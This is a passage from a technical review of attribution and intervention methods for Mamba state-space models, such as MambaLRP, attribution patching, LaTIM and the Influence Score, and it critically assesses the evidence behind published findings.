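An intervention can also mislead, because a model may react to any disturbance of a certain size, regardless of what information the disturbance removes. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention blocks. They replaced a block's output with its average over a set of images and measured the loss of accuracy. Then they applied the same disturbance with its channels shuffled, which keeps its size and location but destroys its relation to what the block computed.

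In the smallest model, the most damaging replacement lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and its shuffled counterpart lowered it by 1.29. The average difference between real and shuffled replacements over all 12 blocks was 0.016 points. The test can detect content, since it found differences of up to 8.7 points in the image transformer DeiT-Small. Replacing a single block in MambaVision also lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there is little content for the test to detect.

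Kakati and Puhan's comparison has no such control, so some of their low correlations could reflect how sensitive the network is at the point of replacement. This explanation may not apply, because the two studies use different models and measure different outputs.

Replacing all six Mamba blocks together gave a clearer result, lowering performance by 3.90 points, 3.7 times the sum of the losses from replacing each block alone. A shuffled disturbance that kept the alignment between blocks lowered performance by 1.80 points. The blocks' computations therefore matter more than any single replacement suggests.

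Kousar and Zia also tested the gates directly by freezing the step size and the write and read coefficients at their averages for each position. The model still had memory, but the image could no longer control it. Freezing them in all Mamba blocks removed 20% to 32% of those blocks' contribution to accuracy, depending on model size.

To check that the method could detect selection when a task requires it, they applied the method to the language model Mamba-130M. The model read 256 random tokens and then the same 256 again, so it could predict the second copy only by using the first. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the next token in the second copy, and how much lower its prediction loss was there than on the first.

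| Frozen in all 24 layers | Copying accuracy | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.1% | 5.81 |
| Step size | 2.5% | 2.70 |
| Write coefficient | 0% | 0.23 |
| Read coefficient | 0% | 0.37 |
| All three | 0% | −1.48 |

This is direct evidence that the gate path can be essential in a language model. MambaLRP gives tokens no relevance for setting these coefficients within the scan, so its scores leave out part of how the model copies. The scores may still identify the right token in the first copy, because that token supplies both the content and its own write coefficient. The omission is more serious for the later token that sets the read coefficient, which determines what the layer retrieves.

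### Attribution patching

Interventions on a whole language model are slow, because each one needs its own forward pass. The standard intervention, activation patching, uses two similar prompts with different answers. It copies one internal activation from the second prompt's run into the first and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change for all activations at once, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two runs:

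$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a .$$

Here $M$ is the measured output, and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations in the two runs. This resembles Gradient × Input, with an internal activation in place of the embedding and the difference between runs in place of the value.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the idea to a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. In the task, a prompt names three friends and then describes two of them giving something to someone, and the model should complete it with the third name. The second prompt changes one name so that the answer differs.

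*Beyond Patching* (2026) scores connections between layers using *edge attribution patching*. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers read, so one can replace layer $i$'s contribution to the input of layer $j$ alone. The method estimates the effect of this replacement by multiplying the gradient at layer $j$'s input by the change in layer $i$'s output. The paper averages the gradients over several partial replacements, as Integrated Gradients does. Without this averaging, it reports, the method underestimates effects where the output is locally flat.

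Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot the estimates beside the real effects of replacing the connections, but they report no correlation or error rate. How closely the two match in Mamba is therefore still an open question, and the paper offers only indirect checks:

- The estimates single out layer 39. Real replacements of layer inputs also had their largest effects at layers 0 and 39.
- Connections that leave layer 39 at positions before the last token had very low scores. Removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.
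- After a further round of pruning, based on real replacements, the remaining connections reached 88% accuracy on new prompts. The full model reaches about 96%.

The second check is the most informative because it tests the estimates against an actual change, but it covers only low scores from one layer. The 88% is weaker evidence because the selection procedure kept adding connections until the model reached 85%, then used real replacements to discard some.

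The study also shows why a position inside the model may not correspond to the token at that position. The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward before the scan stores it. Replacing a name's average representation in the scan's input with another name's changed the model's answer as intended in more than 95% of cases, which confirms that this input carries the names. But the input also sets the scan's coefficients, so the experiment does not separate the direct path from the gate path.

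Error rates are available for transformers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $\Delta$ is the real effect and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. Halving the change halves the estimate but divides this leading error by four, which is why gradient estimates work for small changes and can fail for full swaps. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of real effects across 14 combinations of model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect and 27th by the estimate.

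Most of the error came from the network after the replaced component. The curvature of an MLP neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting for it alone made the estimates much worse. Adding the second-derivative term for the whole network, in five small steps, reduced the error for GPT-2 on the name task from 18% to 3%. A single large step can overshoot, and in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%.

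A good match between estimated and real effects in one model is also weak evidence of a good match in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in $\pi_{0.5}$ the estimates did not capture the size of the effects.

Relevance propagation may give better estimates than ordinary attribution patching. *RelP* (2025) compared the two in eight transformers and found that the relevance-based estimates were often clearly closer to the real effects. It points to normalization layers as a major source of error in the ordinary estimates. Mamba also has these layers, and MambaLRP already supplies rules for them and for the scan, so the same comparison would be straightforward to run on Mamba.

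Researchers have already measured the effects of changing Mamba's internal states, and these measurements could serve as a benchmark for gradient-based attribution. *Towards Universality* (2024) replaced scan states in a model that had to continue a repeated pattern, and found that replacing those in layer 17 had the largest effect. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) restored individual states of Mamba-2.8B while it recalled facts about people, and found strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the person's name.

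## What attributions have been used to say about trained models

Researchers have used attribution scores to study trained Mamba models, for example to test whether a classifier relies on gendered words or to measure how far back in the text a language model uses information. A pattern in the scores can come from the model or from the attribution method, so each finding needs a check that separates the two.

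### Gendered words in biographies

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for gender bias in two of their Mamba classifiers, which assign short biographies to medical occupations. For the classes "surgeon" and "nurse", they measured what share of the five tokens with the highest MambaLRP scores were gendered words. They compared the results with an earlier study's figures for three transformers.

| Model | Nurse | Surgeon |
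|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24% | 14% |
| T5 | 11% | 10% |
| RoBERTa | 6% | 1% |
| Mamba-130M | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 4.2% | 0.1% |

They conclude that the Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the transformers do, and that bias may decrease with model size. In the nurse class, Mamba-130M's share was 5.8% for female words and zero for male ones, but interpreting that difference requires knowing what proportion of the nurse biographies describe women. If most do, female words have more chances to reach the top five, even if the classifier treats "she" and "he" alike.

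The comparison with transformers is weaker evidence. MambaLRP's rules are specific to Mamba, so the transformer figures must come from a different attribution method, which might rank the same words differently. The rankings also depend on tokenization. In one biography, Mamba's tokenizer splits "NURSE PRACTITIONER" into seven tokens, so this phrase alone could fill the top five and exclude "she".

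The trend with size is based on two models, although the team had also fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same data. The word counts behind it may also be very small. If the shares come from the roughly 1,000 test biographies, divided evenly among five occupations, 0.1% is one word and 0.9% is nine.

MambaLRP also does not count a pronoun's effect on what the scan keeps in memory, so it could understate the pronoun's overall effect. Integrated Gradients would address the question more directly if the reference were the same biography with its gendered words swapped. The scores would then divide the resulting change in the "nurse" logit among the swapped words.

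### Relevant tokens in long inputs

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also examined how far back in its context the pretrained Mamba-130M uses information. They prompted it to summarize each of 127 HotpotQA inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The model generated ten tokens per input, and for each one they recorded the positions of the ten most relevant earlier tokens. Most were very recent, but some came from across the whole context. For example, when the model predicted "1972" as the year of an album's release, MambaLRP highlighted dates much earlier in the text. The team concludes that Mamba uses long-range information.

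The retention factors that shrink the relevance of distant tokens also shrink their content in memory, so the preference for recent tokens on the direct path is real. Llama-3, a transformer whose attention layers have no such factors, also favoured recent tokens, though it relied more on tokens at middle distances. Part of this preference therefore probably comes from the task, since the next word usually depends heavily on the few words before it.

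The evidence that the models use distant tokens is less convincing. The analysis counts ten tokens as relevant for every prediction, however small their scores. The plots that compare the models also use a logarithmic scale, so a single distant token remains visible beside a thousand recent ones.

A wide spread of relevant tokens can be misleading. Of the three models, Llama-2 had the most evenly distributed relevant tokens, but it produced repetitive nonsense on inputs longer than its training length of 4,096 tokens. The tokens it appeared to rely on were mostly line breaks and start-of-text markers.

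A reference-based method could test the album example by masking all but the last few hundred tokens. If the probability of "1972" hardly changed, the distant dates together had little effect, even if some of them ranked in the top ten. In one of the team's needle prompts, 6300 was both a room number and the pass key. MambaLRP highlighted the room number, which suggests that the model gave the right answer from the wrong evidence. Changing only the room number would test this.

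### Token-to-token contributions with LaTIM

LaTIM, the decomposition by Pitorro and Treviso, approximates a layer's output at position $i$ as a sum of contribution vectors, one for each token $j$ up to that position:

$$y_i \approx \sum_{j\le i} T_i(x_j).$$

Besides the length of each vector, they use a score called ALTI, which measures how much closer a contribution brings the layer to its final output:

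$$C_{ij} \propto \big[\,\|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\,\big]^+ .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums absolute values, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. If two tokens contribute 5 and −1 to a one-dimensional output of 4, their lengths are 5 and 1. Before rescaling, ALTI gives the first token $4-|4-5|=3$ and the second zero, because the second token's contribution has the opposite sign from the output. A third score, ALTI-Logit, projects the vectors onto the predicted word's output direction and tracks the contributions through all layers.

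To test LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, then checked whether the scores in the layer where copying takes place linked each copied token to its source. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, vector length reached 0.98 in Mamba-2 and implicit attention reached 0.79. In the original Mamba, vector length reached 0.88, implicit attention 0.84 and MambaLRP 0.40.

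MambaLRP's attributions may be accurate despite its low result. The method explains the prediction of the whole network, which also uses the token it has just copied to find its place in the string. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that in their needle prompts MambaLRP usually gave the highest score to the token just before the generated one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't match the expected link to the source. Pitorro and Treviso also counted the positions next to the source as correct because the heatmaps showed that pattern, so their standard for a correct attribution depends partly on the attributions being tested.

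For translation, the attribution scores were compared with reference alignments, which pair each translated word with its source word. On one German–English set, LaTIM's vector lengths had error rates of 0.46 and 0.44 in two sizes of Mamba, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for MambaLRP. But the LaTIM figures come from the best single layer. When LaTIM followed contributions through all layers, its error rates rose to 0.68 and 0.69.

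These results suggest that at least one layer links words to their translations, but they do not show that the final translation depends mainly on those words. The right choice of word often depends on context elsewhere in the sentence, and a faithful method should give that context weight even though an alignment omits it.

### Failures of recall

Pitorro and Treviso then used LaTIM to investigate why Mamba-2 forgets. The models had to find the number paired with a named key in 1,024 tokens of text. With one key, all four model sizes were at least 99% accurate. Accuracy was 58% to 68% with two keys and 28% to 60% with four. In one failure, LaTIM highlighted both the correct number and the wrong number the model gave.

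In another task, the model had to find the three most frequent made-up words in a passage. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences scored much higher than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that models may fail at recall because their focus on relevant tokens is sparse and decays.

Attribution here decays with each repetition of a word, not with distance from the answer. The fading of old content cannot explain this pattern, because an early occurrence is multiplied by more retention factors than a late one and would therefore fade more. Perhaps the layer writes less for a word it has already stored.

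The accuracy figures, in percent, also favour early tokens:

| Position of the requested key | Mamba-2 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two | 74.3 | 65.4 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| Second of two | 41.2 | 47.3 | 59.1 | 43.6 |
| First of four | 46.9 | 53.6 | 82.0 | 64.4 |
| Later of four | 22.2 | 26.7 | 53.4 | 31.8 |

In the 370-million-parameter model, accuracy was 38% higher when the requested key was the first of two and 101% higher when it was the first of four. The paper's main text reverses this result by giving both figures as declines, but accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%.

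It is also unclear whether sparse focus causes the failures. A high attribution score on the wrong number adds little evidence, since the model's answer already shows that it copied that number. Comparing scores on successful and failed prompts would show whether the scores predict failure.

LaTIM also treats the memory coefficients as fixed, so it gives the key's name in the question no credit for setting the read coefficients that help select a number. Kousar and Zia found that Mamba-130M could no longer copy when they froze those coefficients. Some failures could therefore originate in the question, and a method that credits the gate path, such as a version of MambaLIFT for language models, might trace them to it.

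### The Influence Score

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, take a different approach, based on control theory. Their Influence Score uses the coefficients from a forward pass and needs no gradient of the model's output. For token $k$, it adds up the size of the token's possible effect on the layer's output at its own position and every later one:

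$$I_k = \sum_{j=k}^{L} \big\|C_j A_j\cdots A_{k+1}B_k\big\| .$$

For one channel, the score is the sum of the absolute values in column $k$ of the implicit attention matrix. The score leaves out the token's own value, the output gate and what later layers do with the result. It also does not depend on which word is being explained. The published algorithm uses the write vector without multiplying it by the step size, so a token that the layer barely writes can score as if the layer had written it fully.

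Mabrok and Zafari compared Mamba-130M, Mamba-2.8B and another 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. Their mean scores on reasoning prompts were 127, 214 and 292, respectively. Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the score increases with model size and data quality and is a good proxy for a model's capacity. However, they tested the effect of size with only the first two models, and changing the training data raised the score almost as much as making the model over 20 times larger.

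The Influence Score also depends on the scale of a scan's output. Doubling everything a scan outputs and halving the weights of the next projection would double the score without changing any prediction. Raw scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, and the same problem affects the finding that late layers have 6 to 11 times the influence of early ones. MambaLRP's token scores would not change under this rescaling.

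The findings on recency depend even more on the definition of the score. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) had introduced the score for image models in *X-VMAMBA*, where their first version measured only a token's influence on the final hidden state. The corners of the images, where the scan paths start and end, received high scores. Mabrok and Zafari called this an artefact of the method, caused by long products of retention factors, and changed the score to sum a token's influence over all later outputs. That sum suits image classifiers that average the outputs of all positions, but a language model predicts the next word from the last position.

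The definition of influence can determine whether early or recent tokens score higher in the same layer. Suppose a layer reads 100 tokens with a retention factor of 0.9 at every step and read and write coefficients of 1. The first token's influence on the final output is about 0.00003 and the last token's is 1. When influence is summed over all outputs, the first token scores about 10 and the last still scores 1.

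Mabrok and Zafari nevertheless report a strong recency bias in the language models. For the SlimPajama model, prompts with the critical information at the end had a mean score of 282, against 254 for prompts with it at the start. These are averages over whole sequences with different wording, so they do not show which tokens had the most influence. When Mabrok and Zafari compared positions directly, the later, generated tokens scored only 75% to 97% as high as the prompt tokens. The summed score could produce this difference by itself, because later tokens have fewer positions left to affect.

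Neither result supports the advice to put critical instructions at the end of a prompt. In other experiments, Mamba-Codestral-7B was worse at retrieving statements near the beginning of a document, while Pitorro and Treviso's Mamba-2 models did best with the first key. The effect of position seems to vary with the task and the model. It could be measured directly by moving one instruction through an otherwise fixed prompt and recording how the output changes.

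### Agreement with human gaze

Another way to judge attributions is to compare them with what people look at. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network, vision transformers and a Vision Mamba model to classify images, then compared their attribution maps with eye-tracking data. Because these are image models, the results bear only indirectly on language models. The table shows the results for chest X-rays, where the gaze data come from one radiologist. Overlap and correlation both equal 1 for identical maps.

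| Classifier and method | Accuracy | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 63.6% | 0.821 | −0.011 |
| Convolutional network, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Transformer with frozen layers, LRP-based | 73.8% | 0.653 | −0.043 |
| Fully trained transformer, LRP-based | 81.3% | 0.482 | 0.162 |

Overlap with the radiologist's gaze is greatest for the least accurate classifier and smallest for the most accurate. Stefani and colleagues interpret Mamba's high overlap and near-zero correlation to mean that its map covers the right region but has the wrong intensities. A nearly uniform map could produce the same scores because it overlaps with any broad gaze pattern, so the comparison needs a uniform map as a control.

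The attribution rule may also have affected the map and the overlap. Stefani and colleagues describe MambaLRP as sending all relevance at the output gate through the scan, but the original method sends half through the gate branch. The version they describe did worse than the original in the deletion test on Vision Mamba.

Stefani and colleagues caution against calling a model or method better because it resembles human behaviour. Gaze shows what a person looked at, and a classifier may rely on something else. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give an example from Vision Mamba, in which MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark on a photograph. If the watermark influenced the prediction, a faithful map has to include it, even if a person would have little reason to look there. A method that always highlighted the main object would match human gaze more closely but hide any reliance on the watermark.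 Removing the watermark and running the classifier again would show how much the prediction depended on it.
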